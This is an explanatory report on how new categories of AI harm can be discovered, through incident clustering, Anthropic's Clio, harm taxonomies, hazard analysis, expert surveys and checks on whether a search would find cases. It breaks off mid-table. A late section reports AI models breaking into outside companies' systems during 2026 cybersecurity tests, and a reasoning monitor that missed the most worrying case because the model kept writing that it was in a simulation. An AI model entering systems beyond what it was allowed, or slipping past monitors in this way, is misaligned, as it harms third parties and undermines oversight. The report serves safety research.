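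Naming the hidden category was harder. The researchers scored each suggested name from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the real name and its synonyms. No model averaged more than 37 on any dataset, so people should probably still do the naming.

Recognising that something is harmful seems to be easier than recognising that the harm is new. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a filter that separates safe from unsafe requests. Its developers removed four risk topics from the training data, and the filter did about as well on three of them as it had with full training. Its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%, perhaps because asking for a song's lyrics doesn't sound dangerous. Because a filter like this records only "unsafe", it can block a new kind of harm for months without anybody learning that the harm is new.

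### From a pile of reports to a category

In March 2018, more than 90 people went to emergency departments in five US states with unexplained bleeding. The cause was synthetic marijuana laced with rat poison. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* uses this case to show the variety of threats that public health officials must detect. Hospitals send them the free text of emergency patients' complaints, but the standard systems for monitoring this text work best for known illnesses. Presyndromic surveillance instead searches the complaints for threats that fit no predefined illness.

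Category discovery applies the same idea to incident reports. Suppose the team with 1,460 incidents has 113 reports that its classifier marked as out of scope or labelled with low confidence. The team embeds them and runs k-means, a common clustering method. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the reports, assigns each report to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its reports. It repeats the last two steps until little changes.

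The clusters depend heavily on which text the team embeds. If it embeds whole articles, the care home story will probably be grouped with other stories about medicine. If it embeds only a sentence describing the harm, the story may be grouped with one about translators who can no longer work without software. The team embeds the one-sentence descriptions and gets a cluster of nine reports.

Two people read all nine records. Six describe staff who lost a skill after relying on an AI system, two describe workers who lost their jobs, and one describes an outage that stopped work for a day. The computer grouped them because they all involve staff, software and work that didn't get done. The readers keep the six, name the category "loss of skill" and define it as people no longer being able to do a task they used to do, because they came to rely on an AI system for it. They add that an outage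 alone doesn't count and that pupils who never learned the skill belong on a separate list.

The team then has to go back through all 1,460 incidents, because some cases may have been confidently mislabeled and so never reached the unsorted pile. A classifier suggests candidates, and people read them and find six more cases. Four had been labeled as psychological harm and two as financial loss. Each case gets the new label and keeps its old one if that still fits.

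If the team had applied the category only to incidents that arrived after it was created in July 2026, its chart would have been badly misleading:

| Year | Cases if only new incidents get the label | Cases after relabelling old records |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 4 |
| 2026 | 2 | 6 |

The zeros in the middle column show only that the label didn't exist before 2026, so they aren't evidence that the harm began that year. Relabelling the older records replaces those zeros with counts. This takes less work than it used to, because some classifiers read the list of categories together with each text, and a team can add a definition without retraining the model. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such classifier, Roblox Guard 1.0, which its developers designed to handle categories it had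 not seen in training.

A team can test the whole procedure by hiding a category that it already knows. *Semantic Scan* (2016) did this with emergency department complaints. It removed every complaint with a particular diagnosis code, then put some back as a simulated outbreak to see whether its program would detect them. An incident team could remove the label for voice-cloning scams and check whether those reports form a cluster. This would be an easy test, though, because a well-known harm has many more reports than a new one.

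### What human coders added

People can also find new categories by reading every report, as Li and colleagues did in their study of 499 generative AI incidents. They merged two earlier lists of harms and had two coders practise together on a tenth of the incidents. The coders then coded the rest independently and met regularly to settle disagreements.

The researchers made two main changes to the list of harms. Earlier lists treated a privacy violation as one specific harm, so they created a "Privacy & Security" category and filled it with types from a study of 321 privacy incidents. They also added "overburdening ecosystems", for cases where AI-generated material floods a place meant for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submissions because editors could not keep up with poor AI-written stories. Earlier work had covered the gradual loss of human creativity,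 but not the immediate burden on the people who sort through the material.

The list of causes changed more. The researchers started from a taxonomy of engineering failures and split its "implementation failures" into three: hallucination, failures of common sense, and failures to follow the norms of a situation. But many incidents came from how people used a system that worked as designed, so the researchers added causes such as malicious use and undisclosed use. The final list had 14 failure modes in four groups. Malicious use, the most common cause with 198 incidents, was not in the original taxonomy.

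The published total of 41 harms includes only those that the coders found. The full codebook has others that they never applied, and the researchers left these out of their chart. A reader who sees only the chart can't tell which harms the coders looked for but didn't find.

Jiao and colleagues had a similar experience with incidents involving children. They took their broad categories from taxonomies written with adults in mind, and a pilot showed that these had no adequate type for sexualisation, sexual exploitation, compulsive use or over-reliance.

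The categories people find also depend on the question they ask. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents, many from the same database that Li and colleagues used, but they looked for damage to the companies that deploy chatbots. Their ten categories include "brand damaging conduct", which a study of harm to the public would be unlikely to use, and "vulnerable individual misguidance", which covers chatbots that miss signs of danger or encourage self-harm.

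### Clustering chatbot conversations

A company with millions of conversations a day cannot read every record. Anthropic built Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) to find patterns in how people use its chatbot, Claude. A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. The system embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means. A model then names each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

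Clio found misuse that nobody could have seen in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned the network. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to start sexual role-play. Clio also exposed accounts that were reselling access to Claude. All three broke Anthropic's existing rules, so they were hidden cases of known misuse rather than new types of harm.

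Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and they compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. This comparison can reveal a blind spot without a set of known cases, provided that the rating model doesn't have the same one.

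In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can map common topics, but not that it can find a rare harm. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it may group outliers badly, is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio also normally discards small clusters to protect privacy. Anthropic turns that rule off for safety investigations, which only a few authorised staff can see.

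### New harms in Reddit posts

AI companies can search their users' conversations, but outsiders need public text. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts that seemed to describe AI harms and extracted 1.6 million short concepts from them, such as "API token leaks". It then merged these into about 43,000 concepts and organised the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without being given an existing taxonomy.

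The resulting taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. It also included harms that the MIT list lacks, such as unfair pay algorithms for gig workers and extra work for employees when managers adopt AI too early.

The most striking addition is grief over the loss of an AI companion, which Rowe and colleagues did not find in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. About 8,500 posts describe it, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Rowe and colleagues write that the effect was visible in their data within days. The posts did appear that quickly, but they built the taxonomy from all 18 months of data, after both peaks, so the study doesn't show that their method would have identified and named the harm as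 quickly.

The filter also misses more harms than its reported recall of 97% suggests. That figure comes from a sample of 100 posts, half of which the filter had flagged, and implies that it missed one harm among the 50 unflagged posts. In the full collection, unflagged posts outnumber flagged ones by about nine to one. If the filter missed harms in one of every 50 unflagged posts there too, it missed roughly 100,000 posts and its recall was about 80%. These estimates are imprecise because they rely on a single miss. About 30% of the flagged posts in the sample did not describe an AI harm, although a later step may have removed some of those.

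Rare harms can be left out of the taxonomy even when the filter finds posts about them. Some posts described the missing MIT risks, but too few to form a subcategory. None of the 47 subcategories covers environmental damage, because more than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing and few people can connect pollution to a particular chatbot. A harm that has a nearly empty category in an expert taxonomy can therefore have no category in one built from users' complaints. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the method is likely to miss harms that mainly affect other people.

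### Strange reports and ordinary harms

Unusual reports often don't describe a new type of harm. A novelty detector trained on English news might flag a Swahili article because of its language, or a report of routine fraud because the journalist wrote it as a poem. Even when the detector correctly flags a new topic, somebody still has to decide whether anyone was hurt.

Records of a new harm can also look ordinary. Each rejection letter from the hiring program that marks down carers reads like any other, so neither a novelty detector nor clustering is likely to detect the harm from the text.

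Researchers partly choose the number and size of clusters. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes 51,693 chatbot replies that made a simulated user's crisis worse. The researchers sorted them into four broad groups and 15 smaller ones, using a score that favours compact, well-separated clusters. They allowed between two and 15 broad groups and required each to have at least 50 replies. Under that rule, the nine reports in the invented example could not have formed their own group, and "loss of skill" would have ended up in a larger cluster about workplaces. A team looking for rare harms should allow very small clusters, try several embeddings and read the reports that don't fit any cluster.

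None of this helps with a harm that left no record, because there is no text to score or cluster.

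## Naming possible harms without any records

Engineers, ethicists and companies list possible harms before anyone is hurt, so their lists may include harms that no one has reported. A researcher can compare such a list with an incident database to find the entries with no recorded cases. These entries are candidate empty categories, though careless matching will make some recorded harms look unrecorded.

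### Subtracting the record from the list

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) provides a list to start from, with 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Khan and Prithula check each category against 11 ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care. The types range from familiar ones, such as fraud and job loss, to "neurotechnological harm" and the theft of somebody's personality. A separate list of possible victims includes the dead and extraterrestrials.

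Before comparing two lists, a researcher has to check that they list the same kind of thing. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of harms from speech generators, reports that the AIAAIC Repository uses 15 risk categories in addition to its harm types. One of them is anthropomorphism, which means treating a machine as if it were a person. Anthropomorphism can lead to harm but isn't itself a harm, so it will have no counterpart in a list of injuries and losses.

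The entries then have to match in meaning and in level of detail. Names are a poor guide to meaning. For the MIT taxonomy, *The AI risk repository* (2024) compared the description of each risk with the description of each category. A researcher who does the same with an incident database might get results like these (the entries are real, but the findings are invented):

| Entry on the list | First look at the database | After checking | Conclusion |
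|---|---|---|---|
| Personality theft | No such category | Voice-cloning cases are under "fraud" | Naming mismatch |
| Failure of a water system | No such category | "Infrastructure damage" covers it, along with power cuts and much else | Read those incidents before deciding |
| Anthropomorphism | No such category | It is a cause of harm | Remove it from the comparison |
| Neurotechnological harm | No such category | No similar case under any name | Candidate empty category |

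Only one of the four apparent gaps remains. It raises the same questions as any other empty category, starting with whether anyone uses AI in brain implants.

### What developers and researchers expected

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares two sets of expected risks with recorded incidents. The first comes from model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. In July 2024 the researchers downloaded 461,181 of these from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the default template in place. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the remaining sections. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 2,863 risks.

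The second set was the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. For actual harms, the researchers used the 869 incidents in the AIID in January 2025. They sorted all three into MIT's seven broad domains:

| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures (two domains) | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
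| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about faults they could see while testing a model, such as errors on long texts, and largely missed what other people might do with it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, more than three times the share of developers' listed risks that involved malicious use of any kind. One video generator's model card listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", but readers would have to infer that scammers could use those faces in deepfakes.

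According to the catalogue, academic researchers also overlooked malicious use and misinformation. That seems harsh for malicious use, since 17% is not far below 22%. The gap is wider for misinformation, and another dataset gives that conclusion some support. Le Jeune and colleagues collected chatbot failures from public reports and found that misinformation was the most common hazard.

The last two rows are the most useful for finding empty categories. Their share of researchers' lists is three to five times their share of the incidents. The catalogue describes this emphasis as forward-looking, because systemic harms develop slowly and are hard for journalists to trace. That may well be right, but the table would look the same if researchers had exaggerated these harms.

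Shares are also hard to compare. They have to add up to 100%, so a wave of deepfake scams would shrink the share of environmental harm even if the number of environmental cases stayed the same. The developers' column also counts copied text. Each distinct mention appears about ten times on average, often because somebody adapted a model and kept its card. At this level of detail, every domain has entries in every source, so the comparison reveals neglected areas but no missing types. Two narrower types, AI systems pursuing their own goals and a lack of transparency, were nearly absent, each making up less than 1% of incidents, or at most eight cases.

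### What companies left out of their filings

The opposite gap consists of harms that happened although nobody had listed them as a risk. *Whose Risks Count?* looks for it in the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where they must describe the risks that matter to investors. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into MIT's 24 narrower risk types. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after. They then checked whether those reports mentioned the type of risk:

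| Mentioned before the incident | Mentioned afterwards | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 |
| No | Yes | 99 |
| Yes | No | 7 |
| No | No | 950 |

Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a type that the company never disclosed. This share varied widely depending on who was hurt. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of harmful content. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in any filing. Across all companies, filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information.

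Companies may foresee societal harms that they don't disclose. A company's lawyers may know that a product could hurt newspapers, for example, but leave that risk out because it won't cost shareholders anything. Prior disclosure of societal harms was 1% in the real data, compared with 29% when the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, so the low rate is not just chance.

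Disclosures of AI harms also seem to reflect the general mood about AI more than a company's own accidents. The share of companies whose filings disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 46% two years later. Only 6% of new disclosures followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous year. A list of harms compiled from corporate filings would include many crashes and chatbot errors but almost no damage to the public.

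The study also measured how the level of detail in the harm categories affects the result. Filings missed 98% of the societal harms when the study used 24 types, but only 58% when it used the seven broad domains. The disclosures were the same in both cases, but under the broad domains a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counted as a warning about damage to the news media.

Two of the 24 types had no incidents among the 1,901. Those types may still appear in the full collection of 9,001 incidents, because the researchers had to leave out 6,771 that involved no company registered with the SEC. Malicious use fell from 43% of all incidents to 8% of the matched ones for much the same reason. A researcher who finds no incidents of a type after this much filtering should check the full collection.

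### Working through one system: an alarm for sepsis

In hazard analysis, analysts start with a particular system and work out how it could hurt somebody. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control, so analysts examine who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a program under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The program raises an alarm before doctors suspect anything, and a doctor decides what to do.

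STPA has four steps:

1. **List the losses to avoid.** Rismani and colleagues named four: death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and loss of patients' privacy. The analyst also lists the hazards that could lead to them, such as a model that performs too poorly.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The doctor controls treatment, and the program informs the doctor. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alarm, the program is in effect controlling the doctor, and the diagram has to change.
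3. **Ask how each control action could be unsafe.** An action can be unsafe because somebody takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. **Work out why that might happen.** A doctor who doesn't understand the reason for an alarm might order the wrong test. The team that prepared the data might have chosen misleading clinical measurements.

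Applied to the alarm, the third step gives something like this (the examples are illustrative):

| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if the alarm doesn't sound? | A baby has sepsis, and staff take the silence as reassurance |
| What if it sounds when it shouldn't? | A healthy baby gets needless blood tests and antibiotics |
| What if it sounds too late? | A nurse has a suspicion but waits for the program to confirm it |
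| What if it goes on too long? | It keeps sounding after a negative test, and staff learn to ignore it |

The third case is the most interesting for someone studying incident records. The program eventually gives the right answer and the nurse follows a routine that looks sensible, so a journalist would have little to report. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out more generally that a loss can occur even when every component in the loop works properly.

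HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through a design part by part and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than" and "late", to what is supposed to happen in each part. Using a fixed set makes it harder to skip the dull cases. For the flow of laboratory results into the sepsis program, "no" means the results never arrive, "other than" might mean they belong to a different baby, and "late" means the program calculates a score before they come in. For each deviation, the team writes down possible causes, the consequences and any existing safeguard.

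Both methods are better at finding new routes to a known harm than at finding new kinds of harm. STPA starts with a list of losses, which Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing from existing taxonomies, regulations and consultation with the people affected. The four losses in the sepsis study do not include nurses gradually losing the ability to spot sepsis themselves. Unless somebody adds that loss to the list, analysts have no reason to look for it in the later steps. Consultation can help. For an image generator, Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15 artists and developers, and the losses they listed included loss of creativity and loss of diversity.

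The results are at least specific enough to act on. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that teams can use the method early in a design or on a system already in use. If the system is already in use, the hospital's own logs might show how often a nurse's first note of concern came before the alarm. Analysts can also turn a hazard into a rule to monitor. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the rule that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities, and a second for detecting when they don't. A company could log every breach of the first rule, whether or not anyone was hurt.

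### Asking a language model to imagine harms

Language models can write long lists of harms in seconds, and several tools use them for this. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* describes three. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and rates each one under the EU AI Act. Farsight shows news stories about related incidents to people building a prototype and helps them think about who might be affected. AHA! uses short fictional scenes to collect possible harms from language models or from paid online participants.

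No published study appears to have measured whether such tools, or STPA and HAZOP, name types of harm that incident databases lack. There are reasons to expect fewer new types than the length of the lists suggests. The models have learned from articles and risk frameworks that human experts wrote. The catalogue also recommends grounding the suggestions in incident databases and existing lists, which should make them more accurate but will also steer them towards harms already recorded.

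A test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take an old model whose training data ends in 2021, ask it what harms text generators might cause, and check whether its answers include the large number of poor AI-written stories that later led magazines to close submissions. A current model wouldn't work because its training data includes reports of what happened to the magazines.

### What 272 experts expected

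Expert surveys are another way to rate harms that have few or no records. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

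Each expert rated only those of the 24 MIT risk types they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five severity levels to show how likely each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

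Expert opinion and incident counts can differ widely, as they do for environmental harm. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 12%, even with practical, cost-effective precautions, while the MIT tracker's older count included only one incident. The two figures are compatible because the count covered only direct damage, while the experts could also consider diffuse harm.

The probabilities may well be too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths.

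For finding unnamed harms, the fixed list is a bigger limitation than the numbers, because experts could not give a probability to any risk outside the 24 listed. The severity scale also had no separate place for psychological harm, since it used the same ten areas of harm as the early MIT tracker. This may have affected the results. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns but only twentieth by severity, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may have missed some of what worried people.

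Harm to AI systems themselves was on the list of 24, but the rating scale did not cover it. Experts were instructed to adapt the column for human rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their main charts and warn readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. Ranking fixed entries, as OWASP's experts also did, can only show which known worries lack records, so a survey meant to find new types of harm would do better to start with an open question about what the list leaves out and add the answers before the rating begins.

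### Red teams and wider questions

Red teaming could in principle find harms that nobody has named. It began with Prussian war games in the early nineteenth century and was meant to challenge a plan's assumptions. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red teaming mostly doesn't find unnamed harms, because testers concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect how people will use it. Many testers also know little about law, history or other cultures, and most of the testing is in English.

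Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine the whole life of a system, from the first idea to its retirement, and to include people from outside engineering. Such a team might ask of a hiring program who would be worse off if it worked exactly as planned, which could lead to the applicants who took time off to care for a relative. No amount of testing for offensive output would do that. But the proposal is an argument from experience in cybersecurity, and Majumdar and colleagues don't test whether broader teams find more types of harm. What a red team finds is also only a possibility until somebody checks whether it has happened to anyone. (A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence still.)

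### Foresight and its critics

The case for imagining harms in advance is partly moral. A database can't record a harm until somebody has suffered it or come close, and for slow harms the first report may come years after the damage began. Analyzing the sepsis alarm takes some meetings, and its design is much easier to change before the hospital installs it than afterwards.

Critics reply that the lists are long, hard to test and shaped by whoever wrote them. The MIT repository has grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Khan and Prithula report that their taxonomy covers every harm in more than 1,500 AIAAIC incidents, and they also tried it on the futures in 16 works of science fiction. This shows that the categories are broad enough to cover past harms and many that haven't happened, but it isn't evidence that the categories with no recorded incidents describe real harms. Le Jeune and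 colleagues object that most work on chatbot harms starts from regulations and theory, and too little examines actual failures.

The evidence supports the critics' claim that a list of harms depends on who writes it. Developers wrote about bugs, companies about costs to shareholders, and academics about society. However, incident databases are also biased, and they are most likely to miss the slow and private harms that foresight is supposed to catch. The lists should be used to decide where to look, but an entry should never count as a case of harm. Several lists by different kinds of people are more useful than one very long list.

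### What would count as a successful prediction

A useful prediction names the system, the victims, the harm, a deadline and the place where evidence would appear. An example is "By the end of 2028, at least one hospital's safety reports will describe a baby whose treatment began late because staff were waiting for a sepsis alarm." "AI may harm patients" is not a useful prediction, because no outcome could prove it wrong. Somebody other than the author should decide whether a prediction has come true.

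Many corporate filings that seem to have named a harm in advance are too vague to be of much use. *Whose Risks Count?* used two language models to compare 94 incidents with the wording of earlier filings in which a company had disclosed that type of risk. One model classified the filing as describing the harm for the same kind of system in 46 cases, as giving only a general warning in 43, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", and as describing something else in five.

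Even a specific warning may not predict a new type of harm. Tesla told investors in February 2021 that it expected its cars to be involved in further accidents causing death or injury. It was right, but such accidents had already happened. A prediction identifies a new type only if it comes before the first known case.

A fair score also has to include the misses. Suppose ten new types of harm enter the records over two years, and two teams had each published a list beforehand (the numbers are invented):

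| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 40 | 1,000 |
| New harms it named | 4 | 8 |
| Share of the ten new harms | 40% | 80% |
| Share of entries that came true | 10% | 0.8% |
| Days of checking per success, at one day an entry | 10 | 125 |

The long list looks better if the work is ignored, but whether it justifies the extra 960 days depends on how bad the other four harms are.

An entry may be right even if no matching incident is recorded by the deadline, because the harm could have happened without being recorded. A prediction can also prevent the harm it describes. Hospital managers who read the forecast about sepsis alarms might tell nurses never to wait for one, and then no baby would be treated late. Near misses would help to settle such cases. If nurses often suspected sepsis hours before the alarm sounded, according to the hospital's logs, the danger was real even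 though nobody was hurt.

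## Searching for cases and testing whether the search would find them

By 15 July 2026, AI models had broken into outside companies during testing at least five times, but a database category for such incidents would probably still have been empty. Most of the break-ins came to light over the next two months because companies reviewed records they already had.

### The break-ins of 2026

The first case to become public was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Its security team detected the intruder, and the company disclosed the breach on 16 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model was behind it (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own and that it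 had been testing them at the time. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented, and the head of Hugging Face called it "possibly the first of its kind".

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records, and by the next day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The earliest, from April, predated the case OpenAI had announced. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three cases involved tests built by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities for several AI developers. Irregular then told other customers about cases of their own.

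The dates below come from the companies' statements, including a second one by OpenAI (2026) and a September assessment by Anthropic, and from two news reports, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | When it became public |
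|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 9–13 July | Investigated after unusual activity on both companies' systems | 16 July |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | Searched its test records | 30 July |
| OpenAI, a separate case | Before 29 July | Irregular told it | 4 August |
| Meta | Not published | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Anthropic, a fourth case | January | Searched records that its first search had left out | 9 September |
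| Google, three cases | May | Irregular says it told all the developers in late July | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed the intruder on its own. But live monitoring can work, as it did in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute began on 25 July, in which models from OpenAI and another developer went outside the permitted systems. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days later, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

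Strictly speaking, the break-ins were an unnamed harm. The MIT severity scale, for example, has no category for them and would have split them among privacy, property and lost money. But if someone had created a category in June 2026 with a count of zero, that count would have been wrong, because a break-in had happened five months earlier.

It is still hard to say how many cases there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures after 30 July "are not materially separate incidents" because they share a cause, whereas Google confirmed three incidents of its own. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the Meta case. The summary in *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts the model's changes to the other company's systems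 as harm to property.

Google and Anthropic also explained their cases differently. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google did not regard its cases as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Anthropic first described its three cases as closer to an operational failure, but judged them to be misalignment after studying them for longer. A category for harm from misaligned models would therefore have gained three records between July and September from events that were already known.

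### Asking for an answer when there is nothing to report

Google disclosed nothing for about seven weeks after the date Irregular says it told the developers. An outsider couldn't tell whether Google had found a case, had looked and found none, or had never looked.

Public health officials use zero reporting to tell an absence of cases from a missing report. In polio surveillance, hospitals and clinics send a report every week or month even if they have seen no suspected cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) wants at least 80% of the expected reports to arrive on time, and reports of zero count towards that target. If a clinic sends nothing, officials contact it to ask rather than recording a zero.

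Suppose a regulator asks ten AI developers every quarter whether any of their models entered an outside system without permission. Seven answer "none", one reports two cases and two don't reply. A database that collects only incidents would show only the two cases. If the regulator published all the answers, readers would also see that two developers hadn't replied. The EU, California and New York laws require a report only after an incident that passes a legal threshold, so they don't produce a list of every developer's answer.

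On 31 August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, volunteered something close to a zero report. It had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and had no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party during them (METR, 2026). This is more useful than saying nothing, but METR did not say how many runs it had scanned or how likely the scan was to catch a case. It promised a fuller update.

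The weakness of zero reporting is that a clerk can write "0" every week without opening a patient's file. Someone therefore has to test whether the people reporting zeros would have found a case if there had been one.

### Finding what ought to be there

Polio can suddenly make a child's limbs weak and floppy, a condition called acute flaccid paralysis. So can other illnesses, such as Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. These other illnesses occur even where there is no polio, so the WHO expects a working surveillance system to find at least one case of non-polio paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and two in regions where polio is endemic.

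A district with 400,000 children should find at least four cases of paralysis from causes other than polio. If it reports no paralysis at all, its reporting is probably faulty, because a working system would have only about a 2% chance (e⁻⁴) of finding no cases. If it finds five cases and a laboratory rules out polio in all of them, its report of zero polio cases is much more trustworthy.

The non-polio cases are positive controls, known or expected cases used to check that a search would find the harm. They work well because doctors can't reliably tell the illnesses apart at the bedside. Whatever the cause, a parent has to bring the child in, a doctor has to recognise the paralysis, and somebody has to report it and collect samples. The WHO checks the later steps separately: staff should collect two stool samples from at least 80% of the children, at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days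 of the start of paralysis.

A control tests only the filters it passes through, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether the search would find poliovirus infections that cause no paralysis, which are about 199 in 200. In 2013, Israeli laboratories found wild poliovirus in sewage although no child there had developed paralysis.

Some AI harms have natural controls of this kind. For example, a chatbot company might search its logs for replies encouraging self-harm and find none. OpenAI's figure is that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so a company with a million similar users should see about 1,500 such people a week. If the search found none of their conversations, whatever the chatbot replied, the search is broken. If it found 1,400 and reviewers judged every reply acceptable, the absence of harmful replies is worth reporting.

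Break-ins by models have no steady background rate, so a team has to test its search on known cases. Anthropic did this with its second search, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Four cases make a small test, because a search that finds only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Earlier searches had also already found these four, so the test leaves out the kinds of cases that such searches miss.

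Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, caught two of them but missed the one that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, the model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the harm as unreal. A company that relied on this monitor alone could have reported in good faith that it had no cases of the most worrying kind.

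A team with no known cases can test its search by planting invented ones. Giving synthetic reports to a classifier tests only the classifier, but the team can also, with the management's consent, send invented complaints through the ordinary customer service form and see how many reach the people who count incidents. If 18 of 20 arrive, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, although with a sample that small the true figure could be as low as about 72%. The team must keep a list of the complaints it planted, or they may be counted as real incidents.

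### How much an empty search proves

Search sensitivity, *s*, is the chance that the whole search finds at least one case if the harm is present. Let *p* be the probability that somebody gave to the harm being present before the search. If people check every apparent case, so that false ones don't count, the rest follows from Bayes' rule:

1. The harm is absent with probability 1 − *p*, and the search then always comes back empty.
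2. The harm is present but missed with probability *p*(1 − *s*).
3. The total chance of an empty search is therefore (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *s*), which simplifies to 1 − *ps*.
4. The probability that the harm is absent, after an empty search, is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *ps*).

| Probability of harm before the search | Absent after an empty search, *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
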